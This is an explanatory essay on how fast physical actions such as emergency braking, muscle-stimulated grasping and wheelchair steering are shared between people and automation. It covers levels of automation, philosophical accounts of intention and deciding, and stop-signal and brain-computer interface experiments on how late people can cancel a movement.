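# Human control of fast physical actions shared with automation

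## The parts of a fast action and the ways to share it

Many machines now take part in human movements that last about a second. Emergency brakes slow cars, robots filter the tremor out of a surgeon's hand, powered wheelchairs steer around obstacles, and electrical stimulators contract their wearers' muscles. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with technical systems, have debated since at least the 1970s how to divide such work between person and machine. Neuroscientists and philosophers also ask in what sense a person decided on a movement if a machine supplied part of it.

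Suppose a driver is travelling through a town at 50 km/h when the van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car. The driver sees the car at the same instant as the automatic emergency brake detects it and sounds a warning. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets the conditions for approving such brakes. Its original text required the warning to come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking if the system could foresee the collision that early and the car was going too fast to avoid it altogether. The brake must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and the driver must have a way to interrupt the braking.

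A driver with quick reactions will have a foot on the brake pedal just before those 0.8 seconds run out, while a driver with average reactions will press it when the car is already braking. A passenger would notice little difference, but the quick driver started the braking, whereas the machine started it for the average driver. It could be said that the machine did early what the slower driver was about to do anyway, or that the machine decided and the driver went along with it. The question is which parts of such an action a person can hand over and still be the one who decides it.

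### Five parts and their timing

Braking for a stopped car involves several steps. The driver has to perceive the car and recognise it as a hazard, choose a response (braking, or steering around it), trigger that response, execute it by moving the foot and pressing the pedal, and correct it as their own car slows, by pressing harder, easing off or steering. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), an American handbook for traffic-safety practitioners, uses a similar list of detection, identification, decision and response. Its measure of response time ends when the driver has just begun to turn the wheel or press the brake, so it excludes the rest of the action, including all the correcting.

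In the laboratory, a person who presses one key when one light comes on, a simple reaction, usually needs about 200 to 250 milliseconds. If there are several lights, each with its own key, the person must also choose which key to press, and this choice reaction commonly takes 300 to 500 milliseconds. The time grows with the number of options roughly according to Hick's law, T = a + b log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for seeing and moving, and b is the time added by each doubling of n + 1. With b at 150 milliseconds, a typical value, going from one option to three adds 150 milliseconds. A machine that takes over the choice therefore saves time by removing the step in which the person would have picked between alternatives.

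Drivers respond much more slowly than people at keyboards because they do not know that a signal is coming, have to work out what it means, and have to move a foot to the brake. TRL's *Driver Reaction Times to Familiar but Unexpected Events*, a simulator study from a British transport laboratory, timed the release of the accelerator and the pressing of the brake separately. It cited about 0.75 seconds as a minimum for the whole response and about 1.5 seconds as enough for most drivers. In *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which draws on four coordinated braking studies, the mean response to an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds. The National Academies give a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. American road designers use 2.5 seconds because a road has to suit nearly everyone who uses it.

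The timeline below shows a driver with average reaction speed and the automatic brake on the same time scale. The 800 milliseconds comes from the regulation and the 1,100 milliseconds from the braking studies. The divisions between them are illustrative.

| Milliseconds after the stopped car comes into view | Driver | Where a machine can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car enters the field of view | Detect the hazard and sound a warning |
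| 0–600 | Perceives the car and recognises that it is standing still | Highlight the hazard, hide what is irrelevant |
| 600–800 | Chooses braking over steering | Recommend a response, or select one |
| 800 | Starts to lift the foot from the accelerator | Trigger the brakes, at the earliest moment the regulation allows in this case |
| 1,100 | Presses the brake pedal | Add force to a weak press |
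| 1,100 to about 2,000 | Presses harder, eases off or steers | Release and reapply the brakes so that the wheels do not lock |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in the 300 milliseconds between the machine's response and the driver's. The United Nations text allows a passenger car approaching a stationary one at that speed to hit it at no more than 25 km/h. If the automatic brake alone, decelerating at a constant 5 m/s², would just meet that limit, a driver braking equally hard but 300 milliseconds later would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h. The case for letting machines trigger fast actions rests on differences of this size. This arithmetic ignores the moment real brakes need to engage after the pedal goes down, which Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, counts separately from the driver's movement time.

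A weakness of any such timeline is its starting point. The van in the example uncovers the stationary car all at once, but hazards on real roads often develop gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that there is then no clear event from which to start the clock, and instead treats a driver's response as a revision of beliefs as surprising evidence comes in. Recordings of real emergencies also cast doubt on fixed reaction times. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016) analysed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that braking depended strongly on how urgent the situation was, measured by looming, the growth of the other vehicle's image in the driver's eye. A claim that a machine braked 300 milliseconds before the driver would have done therefore depends on a model of that driver in that situation, and can be wrong by the full 300 milliseconds.

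### Sharing, trading and supervising

The timeline shows when a machine could step in, but not how the person and the machine would then divide the work. Engineers distinguish three ways to divide it.

In shared control, the human and the machine act on the same movement at the same time. With a lane-keeping assistant, for example, the driver's hands and an electric motor both turn the steering wheel, and their combined force steers the car. In traded control, the human and the machine take turns, and each has full control while in charge, as when a driver lets the car handle the motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit. In supervisory control, the human sets goals and monitors while the machine runs the fast control loop, continually measuring and adjusting.

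Supervisory control developed through work on remotely operated undersea arms. In the late 1970s, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn by 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the computer repeated the turn because the nut was still on the thread. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The arm acted only on the operator's instructions, although the operator made no decisions about individual turns of the nut.

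The arrangements overlap in practice. A driver who trades control to the car on a motorway normally still has to supervise it. Fields also use the terms differently. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) classified 55 systems from games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remote robots and surgery, and they use "shared control" for all of them, including a few that hand whole tasks to the machine. By a count of their table, the machine supervises the human and corrects what the human does in 23 of the 55 systems, including all nine mobility aids. The human supervises the machine in only 9, supervision is mutual in 6, and there is none in 17. Human supervision of a machine is the usual picture and fits automated driving well, but it describes a minority of the systems in this sample.

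People who write about automation also place the human in, on or out of the loop. These terms are looser than the three arrangements and describe the person's current relation to the movement. Someone steering by hand is in the loop, because they physically make each correction. Someone who watches a car steer itself, ready to take the wheel, is on the loop. A person is out of the loop when they are too detached from a running system to notice a fault and take over well, which can happen to a driver who looks at a phone for a few seconds. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, attributes poor responses to failed automation to trouble noticing that something is wrong, trouble understanding what it is, and manual skills that have faded through disuse. People who are out of the loop are no less formally responsible. The National Research Council's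 *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automated workplaces that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known single measure of how much a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. The ten-level scale that most later writers use condenses a much longer table in that report. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the human. It always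 reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

The scale suited slow decisions, such as whether an undersea vehicle should move to another site. For fast actions, level 6 becomes ambiguous because it covers both a veto period of ten seconds and one of a tenth of a second, which hardly anyone could use. The automatic brake, for example, leaves 0.8 seconds between warning and braking, so it is in effect a level 6 system for a driver who can respond in 0.75 seconds and a level 7 system for a driver who needs 1.1 seconds.

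Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They proposed that designers set a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Wickens illustrates the idea with an aid that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. At the stage of assessing the situation, a modest aid displays all nearby aircraft, and a stronger one displays only the most threatening. At the decision stage, a modest aid lets the pilot choose between climbing and turning left, and a stronger one commands a climb and sometimes flies it. The degree of automation combines stage and level, and it rises when the machine does more at any stage or becomes active at a later one.

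Wickens reports an experiment with a simulated robot arm that shows why the stage matters. Participants moved the arm by hand, moved it by hand with an orange line marking the correct path, or left it to an autopilot that followed the same line. Routine performance improved with each step up in automation. On the seventh trial, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. People steering along the line themselves did not do much worse than those with no aid, while those with the autopilot did clearly worse. Both aided groups had the same faulty information, but only the first group still had to steer the arm by hand.

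### Why one number cannot say who decided

Two devices that Cimolino and Graham discuss are both close to level 7 on the old scale. One is a strap that stimulates the forearm muscles, so that the wearer's hand closes on a falling ruler sooner than the wearer could close it. The other is a powered wheelchair whose controller turns it right, along the pavement, when the user pushes the joystick forward, towards traffic. Both devices act without requiring the user's approval, and the users find out what has happened by feeling themselves move.

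But the same number describes two nearly opposite ways of dividing the action between person and machine. The wearer of the strap had already decided to catch the ruler and left the timing to the machine. The wheelchair user decided when to set off, and the machine replaced the direction with its own.

Setting a level of automation for each stage distinguishes the two devices better, since the wheelchair automates the selection of an action far more than the strap does. But the four stages don't fully describe fast movements. They group triggering, executing and correcting under implementation, although a machine can take over any one of these without the others. They also cover what the machine does during the action but leave out what the person decided beforehand, which is most of the person's contribution when using the strap.

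### What "being the decision-maker" may mean

"Deciding" covers several things, and a person can have some of them without the rest. At least five matter for fast actions.

One part of a fast action is choosing the outcome. The driver who decides to stop rather than swerve has done this, and so has the person who puts on the strap to catch the ruler. People can choose an outcome well in advance and in general terms. Every driver wants to avoid a crash, but it is debatable whether such a broad wish counts as choosing this particular stop.

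Choosing when to act is separate from choosing the outcome. For the driver of average speed, engineers and regulators decided in advance when the braking would begin, without knowing about this road or this stationary car. In ordinary braking, the same person chooses the outcome and the moment within a second of each other, so people rarely have reason to distinguish the two choices.

A person who can stop an action may also count as its decision-maker. The United Nations text lets a driver interrupt automatic braking by any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. A driver who does not interrupt the braking has therefore allowed it, if there was time to interrupt it. How late a stop signal can come and still succeed has to be measured, both for a person's own movements and for a machine's.

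A person makes a causal difference to the extent that the outcome would have been different without them. The quick driver presses the pedal at 750 milliseconds, 50 milliseconds before the machine would have acted. Without that press, the car would still have braked, about 0.7 metres further on. By this test, the driver made almost no difference to the outcome, even though the driver's foot stopped the car.

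The last part is the feeling of having done the action, which psychologists call the sense of agency. This feeling need not match who or what set the timing. In a modified version of the ruler-catching device, which Cimolino and Graham credit to Kasahara and colleagues, the stimulation is slightly delayed, because wearers do not feel that they closed their hand if it closes before they notice the ruler falling. With the delay, wearers still catch the ruler sooner than they would unaided and can feel fully in control of the catch, even though the strap still sets when the hand closes.

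## Which part of an action is the decision

A driver who brakes for a stationary car intends several things at once: to get home without a crash, to stop for this car and, in some sense, to press the pedal this hard and this fast. Automation can replace some of these intentions and leave the others with the driver. Which ones a person must keep depends on what each contributes to the action.

### Three kinds of intention

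In *The phenomenology of action*, the philosopher Pacherie (2008) divides intentions into three kinds. A distal intention is a plan for an action that may be an hour or several years away. It sets a goal but leaves open most details, which depend on circumstances not yet known. A proximal intention is an intention to start acting now that fits the plan to the situation the person perceives. A motor intention sets the details of the movement, such as the type of grip, and quickly corrects the movement while the limb is moving. People are largely unaware of these details.

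In Pacherie's account, the driver's plan to get home safely (the distal intention) leads to the intention to brake now (the proximal intention), which leads to the movement of the foot, and all three then control the action together. The distal intention keeps the action in line with the driver's reasons, and may lead the driver to abandon a manoeuvre because of its side effects. The proximal intention keeps track of the immediate goal and the surroundings, but only at the speed of conscious perception and thought, so it can do little in a fast exchange of tennis shots.

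Pacherie describes an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which motor control escaped people's intentions altogether. Participants pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped, changed colour or did both just as the hand set off. They were told to follow the target if it only jumped, but to stop moving if it changed colour. When it did both, participants made very fast corrections, within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, and pointed at its new position instead of stopping. So even without a machine, people do not consciously decide on their fastest corrections. Anti-lock brakes that release and reapply the pressure therefore take over very little that the driver would otherwise have decided.

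Some philosophers doubt that motor intentions are intentions. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of them violate constraints that intentions should meet, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, resist treating the brain's representations of movements as just another kind of intention. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, concede that people have only partial access to the contents of their motor intentions, but reply that motor intentions stay consistent with a person's other aims because the proximal intention constrains them and monitoring at all three levels catches discrepancies. Their reply also suggests a test for machines. Automatic motor control, whether in a spinal cord or a brake controller, carries out a person's decision if the person's other intentions constrain it.

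Pacherie took the terms "distal" and "proximal" from Alfred Mele. A distal decision is about doing something later, and a proximal decision is about doing it straight away. Mele has a narrower idea of deciding, which he defines in *Free Will and Science* as the momentary act of forming an intention. He thinks people decide only when they are uncertain what to do. A man who unlocks his office every morning intends to unlock it but makes no decision, though he might have to make one if he heard a fight inside.

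If Mele is right, many fast actions contain no decision at the time of acting, because the person settled the matter earlier or never had any doubt. People can therefore leave motor control to a machine and still decide what they do, but not if they also leave it all their distal intentions, because a movement that serves no goal of theirs is not something they decided on. It is less clear whether they need to keep the proximal intention. A device that triggers the movement makes that intention unnecessary, and people disagree about whether anything important is lost without it.

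### The argument from the machine's choice of moment

Someone who thinks the machine becomes the decision-maker could argue as follows:

1. Whoever settles what happens is the decision-maker.
2. In a fast action, the moment and form of the movement settle what happens.
3. The machine sets both the moment and the form.
4. So the machine is the decision-maker.

The argument works only if "settles" means the same thing in the first two lines. In Mele's sense, a person settles a question by forming an intention. Whoever settles what happens in this sense decides it, almost by definition, but the moment of a muscle contraction settles nothing in this sense. In a looser sense, an event settles what happens if the outcome depends on it. A coin toss can settle which team kicks off in this looser sense without being a decision. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that a brake controller,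 unlike a coin, responds to information about the road. The argument is therefore strongest against machines that select between outcomes based on the situation.

A machine takes over a real decision about timing when the person has a choice of moments and the choice matters, as when a driver picks a gap in traffic. In the example of the stationary car, braking 300 milliseconds later meant a harder crash, but the driver wanted the brakes on as early as possible, so there was little to choose. In the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments, people flexed a wrist whenever they wished, and nothing depended on when they did it. Mele compares this to choosing between two breakfast cereals that one likes equally. The form of a movement matters in the same way, as with the wheelchair that changed where its user went by replacing the user's direction with its own.

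Even a machine that sets the moment of an action may be doing so on the person's behalf. Mele cites a study by Haggard and Magno in which people pressed a button as quickly as they could after a signal. Their muscles became active 231 milliseconds after the signal on average. The participants pressed the button themselves, although the signal set the moment of each press. They had formed a conditional intention to press when the signal came, and Mele considers whether this intention and the signal together produced the press, with no further intention to act now. The comparison with muscle stimulation is imperfect because a person could miss or ignore the signal, while a current through the skin contracts the muscle directly.

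### The goalkeeper's dive

A goalkeeper facing a penalty does not deliberate over the movement either, yet we still credit the goalkeeper with the save. Routines built over years of training determine when and how the goalkeeper dives. If these routines don't take the decision away from the goalkeeper, perhaps a machine could also set the timing and form of a movement without taking the decision away from the person using it. The strength of this objection depends on how much thinking goes into a skilled movement.

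On the older view, very little of an expert's action involves a decision. In the model that the psychologists Fitts and Posner published in 1967, beginners follow rules with effort and experts act largely automatically. Dreyfus and Dreyfus went further, claiming that when things are going normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" (quoted in Pacherie and Mylopoulos, 2021, *Beyond automaticity*). On their account, a machine that supplied an expert goalkeeper's dive would take no decision away, because the goalkeeper was not making one.

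Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, argue that cognitive processes contribute to almost all skilled action. In their "meshed" account, automatic and cognitive control work together, with cognitive control handling mainly strategy and contributing more as the task gets harder. They also explain two findings that seem to favour the older view: a second task does not disrupt experts' performance, and experts remember little of what they did. As Pacherie and Mylopoulos describe the theory, even a familiar tennis volley may be difficult, and the player's grasp of the situation shapes how the body prepares for it. They also quote the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who wrote in his memoir that every shot demands a "split-second decision". The memoir is better evidence of what playing feels like than of what produces the movement.

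Pacherie and Mylopoulos offer the feint as a clearer case. A player prepares an attacking forehand and turns it into a drop shot at the last moment. The player could not do this if the stroke, once triggered, ran as a single chain, so they propose that experts represent a stroke as nested groups of steps, with points at which an intention can change what follows. They cite a study in which Bläsing and colleagues asked ballet dancers which parts of two classical movements belonged together. Experts' answers formed a clear hierarchy that matched the phases of the movement, while novices' answers showed almost none. The study supports the idea of nested steps, but sorting tasks cannot show how late in a movement a dancer or tennis player can still change it.

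*Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (Christensen and Bicknell, 2022) describes Christensen riding a mountain bike over rocks and logs while adapting to a new technique and a different bike. He revised and sometimes abandoned his strategy in the middle of an obstacle. This counts against the common view that a person first forms an intention and then simply carries it out. But the study followed only one rider, who also helped create the theory. Getting over such obstacles also takes longer than diving for a ball, so the study provides little evidence about what a goalkeeper can change in 200 milliseconds.

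If the meshed account holds for very fast movements, the goalkeeper is a weaker precedent for the machine. The dive would count as the goalkeeper's own partly because it can still change with what the goalkeeper notices and wants. A strap that completed every attacking forehand as soon as the player began one might hit the ball better than the player could, but the player could no longer feint. The comparison with skill shows that people can decide on a movement without deliberating over it, but they may still lose something when the movement stops responding to them.

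### Deciding by a rule set in advance

A person can also decide before the action starts. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" implementation intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report ample evidence that people who make them are more likely to achieve their goals than those who only set a goal. Gollwitzer's explanation is that the plan puts the action under the control of the expected cue, which then triggers it automatically. Someone who puts on the ruler-catching strap uses hardware to carry out a similar plan, "when the ruler falls, close my hand". The wearer can claim to have decided on every catch by adopting that plan.

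Cases the wearer did not foresee are harder. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that a cue can trigger the planned action even when something unanticipated in the situation makes it a bad idea. Suppose the strap reacts to any falling object, and a kitchen knife slips off the table. The rule covers the knife, but the wearer never thought about knives and would have pulled their hand away. The wearer decided to use the strap, but it would be odd to say they decided to grab the knife.

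An advance choice seems to cover only the cases a person had in mind or knowingly left open. Someone who orders the dish of the day without knowing what it is has still decided to eat it, because they know the kitchen might serve anything and accept that. For someone catching rulers in a laboratory, the choice covers nearly every case. An automatic brake operates in a far wider range of situations, and engineers and regulators set its rule. A driver who has never heard of the brake has decided very little by buying the car, though who is responsible for what the brake does is a separate question.

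A rule in a machine can also outlast the intention behind it. Pacherie notes that people have to keep a distal intention in memory until the time comes to act. If the wearer changes their mind but forgets to switch off the strap, it will keep carrying out the abandoned decision.

### Four cases

The five meanings of "deciding" give different answers in the four cases below. The first is a camera that takes a picture as soon as everyone in view is smiling. The other three involve a device that can close its wearer's hand by stimulating the muscles. In the second case, the device closes the hand just before the wearer would have. In the third, it closes a hand that the wearer would have left open. In the fourth, it would close the hand if the wearer were about to leave it open, but the wearer closes it, so the device never acts.

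| Meaning of deciding | Smile camera | Hand moved slightly early | Hand moved when the wearer would not have | Backup that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the outcome | Photographer | Wearer | Device, unless a choice the wearer still holds covers it | Wearer |
| Choosing when | Camera, by the photographer's rule | Device | Device | Wearer |
| Being able to stop it | Photographer, until the last person smiles | Wearer, if there is time | Wearer, if there is time | Wearer can stop the attempt, but the hand will close |
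| Making a difference | Photographer to whether there is a picture, camera to which instant it shows | Device, to the timing only | Device, to whether the hand moves at all | Wearer makes none to whether the hand closes |
| Feeling of having done it | Likely for the picture, less so for the click | Possible | Possible, but mistaken | Yes |

The photographer decided to take the picture and left the exact instant to the camera, as people do with a self-timer. A child in front of the camera can still veto the picture by refusing to smile, but nobody would say that a child who finally smiles has decided to take the photograph.

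In the two cases where the device closes the hand, the movement may be exactly the same. The cases differ in what the wearer would have done without the device and how close the wearer was to doing it. The 231 milliseconds in Haggard and Magno's study included the time people needed to detect the signal, so any intention to press now must have taken less than that to reach the muscles. By this estimate, a device that acts 50 milliseconds early will often act on an intention the wearer has already formed. A device that acts 300 milliseconds early will move the hand before the wearer has formed the intention, so only an earlier plan or the device's prediction connects the movement with the wearer. The estimate is rough because it rests on the average for one simple task, and Libet placed the brain's decision much earlier, about 550 milliseconds before the muscles become active. Mele disputes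 Libet's figure because Libet's equipment stored brain activity only when a movement followed, so nobody knows how often the same activity occurred without a movement.

The wearer may not be able to tell the two cases apart from their own impression. Mele describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved a computer mouse together over a display of about fifty small objects. Participants rated a stop as more intended if they heard the object's name very shortly before the confederate stopped the cursor on it. People can apparently take a movement someone else made as their own if the right thought comes just before it.

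The backup that never acts comes from Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will force him to do it if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that Frankfurt needed this elaborate arrangement because a person under an ordinary threat can still defy it. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible as he would be without Black. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility need not require control. The wearer of the stimulator arguably still has the alternative of not closing the hand themselves, since the device would close it instead. But the hand would close either way, and the wearer's decision does not seem to depend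 on this alternative.

The wearer in this last case made no difference to whether the hand closed, but still closed it. In a parallel example from Mele, Sally's mother drives her to school, and they arrive at eight. If her mother had not driven her, her father would have, and Sally would have arrived at the same time. Her mother still caused her to arrive when she did. For the same reason, the quick driver who brakes just before the automatic system would have is the one who stops the car. But when the device closes the hand a moment before the wearer would have, the device is what closes it, and the wearer can claim only to have chosen that it should close.

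## How late a person can still stop an action

Whether the wearer of a muscle stimulator can stop it from closing their hand depends on how long people need to cancel a movement and how far ahead of the wearer the device acts. Experimenters have measured the cancelling time fairly well for simple movements, such as lifting a finger or pressing a pedal.

### A race between going and stopping

In a stop-signal task, participants respond to a go signal as fast as they can, but on some trials a stop signal follows and they have to withhold the response. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024) asked nineteen people to hold down a mouse button and lift their finger when an arrow appeared. On 30% of trials, a red octagon replaced the arrow after a short delay, and they had to keep the button pressed. On many of these trials, the computer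 adapted the delay to the participant, adding 50 milliseconds after a successful stop and subtracting 50 after a failure. This moves the delay towards the length at which that person succeeds half the time.

Logan and Cowan explained performance on such tasks in 1984 with a race model. The go signal starts one process in the brain and the stop signal starts another. If the stop process finishes first, the person stays still, and if the go process finishes first, the person moves despite the signal. The time the stop process takes is the stop-signal reaction time. Nobody can observe it directly, because a successful stop leaves no response to time, but researchers can calculate it from the failures:

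P(moving | d) = F(d + S)

Here d is the delay between the go signal and the stop signal, S is the stop-signal reaction time, and F(t) is the share of ordinary go responses that take less than t. The stop process finishes d + S after the go signal, so the person fails to stop whenever the go process finishes sooner.

For example, a person might make a quarter of their ordinary responses within 400 milliseconds of the go signal, half within 450 and three quarters within 500. If this person fails to stop half the time when the stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the go signal, the stop process must finish at 450 milliseconds, and S is 450 − 250 = 200 milliseconds. The model then predicts that the person will fail on a quarter of trials when the stop signal comes at 200 milliseconds, and on three quarters when it comes at 300.

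The calculation assumes that the stop signal does not change the speed of the go process. Participants can also distort the result by waiting to see whether a stop signal will come. Ramawat and colleagues discouraged this by allowing no more than a second for each response.

### A duel with a brain-computer interface

When people press a button whenever they like, the experimenter has no go signal to measure time from. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, solved this with a brain-computer interface, a system that interprets brain activity as it happens. It used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants sat with their right foot next to a pedal, which they could press at any time starting two seconds after a green light came on. They won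 the trial if they pressed while the light was green and lost it if they pressed after the light turned red. The researchers recruited twelve people and excluded two whose brain signals the system could hardly distinguish from background activity.

In the first of the experiment's three stages, the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before the start of a trial. In the other two stages, the classifier analyzed the most recent 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. Before stage three, the researchers told participants about the predictions for the first time and asked them to be unpredictable.

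Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, gives the results in full:

| How the trial ended | Random red lights | Predictions, participants unaware | Predictions, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, but did not press after the red light | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
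| Red light and no sign of movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Whether participants could stop depended on when the red light came relative to the first electrical activity in the calf muscle, and trying to be unpredictable made almost no difference. If the light came more than 200 milliseconds before that activity, participants hardly ever moved. If it came within the 200 milliseconds before it, they began to move but could still avoid pressing the pedal. If it came after the muscle became active, they often pressed. Schultze-Kraft therefore distinguishes two points of no return, one for starting the movement and a later one for completing it.

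The evidence for early cancelling is indirect. A red light with no movement could mean that the participant had cancelled a press or that the classifier had raised a false alarm. To tell these apart, the researchers left the light green on 40% of trials in stages two and three and only recorded when it would have changed. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, which suggests that people could cancel when the light turned red this early. The researchers also trained a classifier on a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms. On trials with a red light and no movement, it reached 58.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance. At least some of these trials were therefore real cancellations, but the experiment can't show how many.

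### Why the estimates differ

The point of no return in the duel, 200 milliseconds before movement, is a deadline for the stop signal to appear. Schultze-Kraft puts the stop-signal reaction time at around 200 milliseconds too, so a red light that appears 200 milliseconds before the movement takes effect just as the movement is due to begin. A person who is already cancelling when the deadline passes may still succeed, because the nerve signal takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from brain to calf.

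People can also change or abandon a movement after the muscles have become active, as the participants who moved without pressing did. The average press took 316 milliseconds from the first muscle activity to the pedal going down. If stopping takes 200 milliseconds, a red light could prevent the press until about 116 milliseconds after the muscle became active. Schultze-Kraft found that the chance of stopping was very low by then, perhaps because a moving foot takes longer to stop than one still on the floor.

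*Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) describes an experiment in which Matsuhashi and Hallett found a later point of no return, about 130 milliseconds before movement. Participants moved a hand whenever they liked while beeps sounded at random. If they were intending to move when they heard a beep, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the beep. Few ignored beeps fell in the period when people were aware of an intention, because they cancelled the movement. Ignored beeps reappeared just before the movement, when it was too late to cancel. The difference from the duel may partly reflect the task, since people usually react faster to sounds than to lights and the nerve path to the hand is shorter than to the foot.

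McGarry and Franks (1996), in *One-line control of a speeded motor response*, cite evidence that a person can stop even later, up to the point where the response is carried out. Ramawat and colleagues detected such late stops with a force sensor fixed to their mouse button. On ordinary trials, the finger began to ease off the button 451 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, but the button registered its release only at 572 milliseconds. On an average of 42 stop trials per person, the finger began to ease off and then pressed down again before the button came up. The button alone would have recorded these trials as perfect stops, along with the 129 on which the force never dropped. Participants who pressed harder at the start released the button more slowly and stopped more easily. So the point of no return depends partly on the state of the limb, which a system that reads only brain activity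 does not measure.

These reversals are a problem for a machine that acts on the first sign of movement. A machine triggered by the first drop in force would have acted about 120 milliseconds before the button, but it would also have acted on all 42 trials in which the person changed course in time, about a quarter of the successful stops.

### Does the readiness potential mark a decision?

The duel's classifier relied on the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that Kornhuber and Deecke described in 1965. It begins, on average, more than a second before a self-paced movement and becomes steeper in the last 400 milliseconds. Libet's participants reported feeling the intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before they moved. Some researchers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision. If that were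 right, a machine that acted on the readiness potential would be carrying out a decision the brain had already made.

Schultze-Kraft's results count against this, because participants could apparently cancel a movement long after the potential had begun. He also describes an alternative account by Schurger and colleagues, in which brain activity drifts up and down at random and a movement starts when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Averaging the activity before many movements would then produce a gradual rise, even if nothing was decided until the end and most rises in activity never led to a movement.

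A proper test has to include rises in the brain signal that lead to no movement. In a recent experiment, fifteen people watched a slideshow in which they advanced some pictures by pressing a button, while others advanced automatically after similar waits. The average brain signal began to build up about 1.1 seconds before a press. But a classifier comparing the two kinds of trial stayed close to chance until about 100 milliseconds before the press, except for a few participants whose presses it could identify earlier. When the classifier instead compared the moments before a press with an earlier part of the same trial, it appeared to predict the press much sooner, even with simulated noise that contained no sign of a coming movement.

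The duel's classifier also learned by comparing movements with an earlier period without movement, so some of its early predictions may have been responses to drifting activity. The slideshow experiment can't rule out an earlier commitment that scalp electrodes don't detect, but it weakens the case for treating a rising readiness potential as a decision.

People's reports do not show when they decide either. In Libet's method, people watch a clock and later report when they felt the intention to move. In the studies that Verbaarschot and colleagues list, the reported time is on average about 150 milliseconds before the movement. With the random beeps, the average is about 1.5 seconds before it. Verbaarschot and colleagues think this difference fits an intention that develops over time better than one that appears all at once.

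None of these experiments clearly bears on choices that matter. *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the duel's classifier predicted whether and when someone would press the pedal, but not which of several actions they would choose. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments by Maoz and colleagues and by Mudrik and colleagues that seem to show no Libet-style readiness potential before more deliberate choices. If these findings hold up, a machine trained on arbitrary presses could miss the decisions people care about most.

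Libet held that people keep control through a conscious veto, even if unconscious activity starts the movement. Schultze-Kraft replies that earlier brain activity may prompt the veto too. The veto is still useful, whatever causes it, because it lets people correct mistakes, as when a driver stops braking after recognising that a supposed obstacle is a plastic bag.

### Braking before the foot moves

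In 2011, Haufe and colleagues tried to detect a driver's intention to brake in an emergency. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) of their own group's work, describes the experiment. Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed another car at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked hard, and they had to brake at once to avoid a crash. The researchers recorded EEG, the electrical activity of the right leg muscles, and pedal movements.

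Before the drivers braked, their EEG showed a response to the brake lights flashing, then one linked to recognising that the flash was important, and a readiness potential for the foot movement. From about 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after the flash, a classifier that used EEG and muscle signals as well as the pedals did better than one that used only the pedals. The researchers estimated that it could save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance at that speed. They later found the same pattern of brain activity, and a similar advantage for the classifier, in twenty people who each drove a real car on a closed test track.

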